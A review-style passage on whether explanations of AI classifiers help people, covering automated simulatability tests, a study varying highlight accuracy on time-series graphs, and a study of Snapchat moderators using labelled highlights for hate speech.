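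Tests that use language models in place of human readers may not show whether explanations help people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that when the category names are visible, concept-based explanations do little better than no explanation. It examines whether the language models take a shortcut and classify the text from their own knowledge of the task. A person reading a clinical note or an unfamiliar application may not be able to do that, so these tests cannot replace studies with nurses or recruiters.

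It is also unclear how accurate an explanation must be to help people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify graphs of values over time. The explanations highlighted regions that matched the part that determined the AI's answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

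Small differences between explanations may therefore have little effect on some users, while larger errors do matter. But even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's answers well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Baer and colleagues chose graphs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. People reading text have a lot of prior knowledge, which might help them notice a bad explanation or lead them to accept a plausible one.

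The clearest benefit for professionals working with text comes from content moderation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the rule the post was said to break, and a third with phrases highlighted and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

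The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, with no significant change in accuracy. Showing the rule alone saved no time. In a later survey, 84% of the moderators preferred the labelled highlights. The labels showed how each phrase related to the policy, which a LIME or SHAP score does not.

These explanations came from human annotators, and Calabrese and colleagues edited them to remove obvious errors. They deliberately included wrong explanations for a tenth of the posts to imitate a fallible system. They did not use automatic explanations because the best available model scored only 53% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. The time saved is therefore an estimate of what mostly accurate, well-designed explanations could achieve. The study did not test whether current post-hoc methods can match it.
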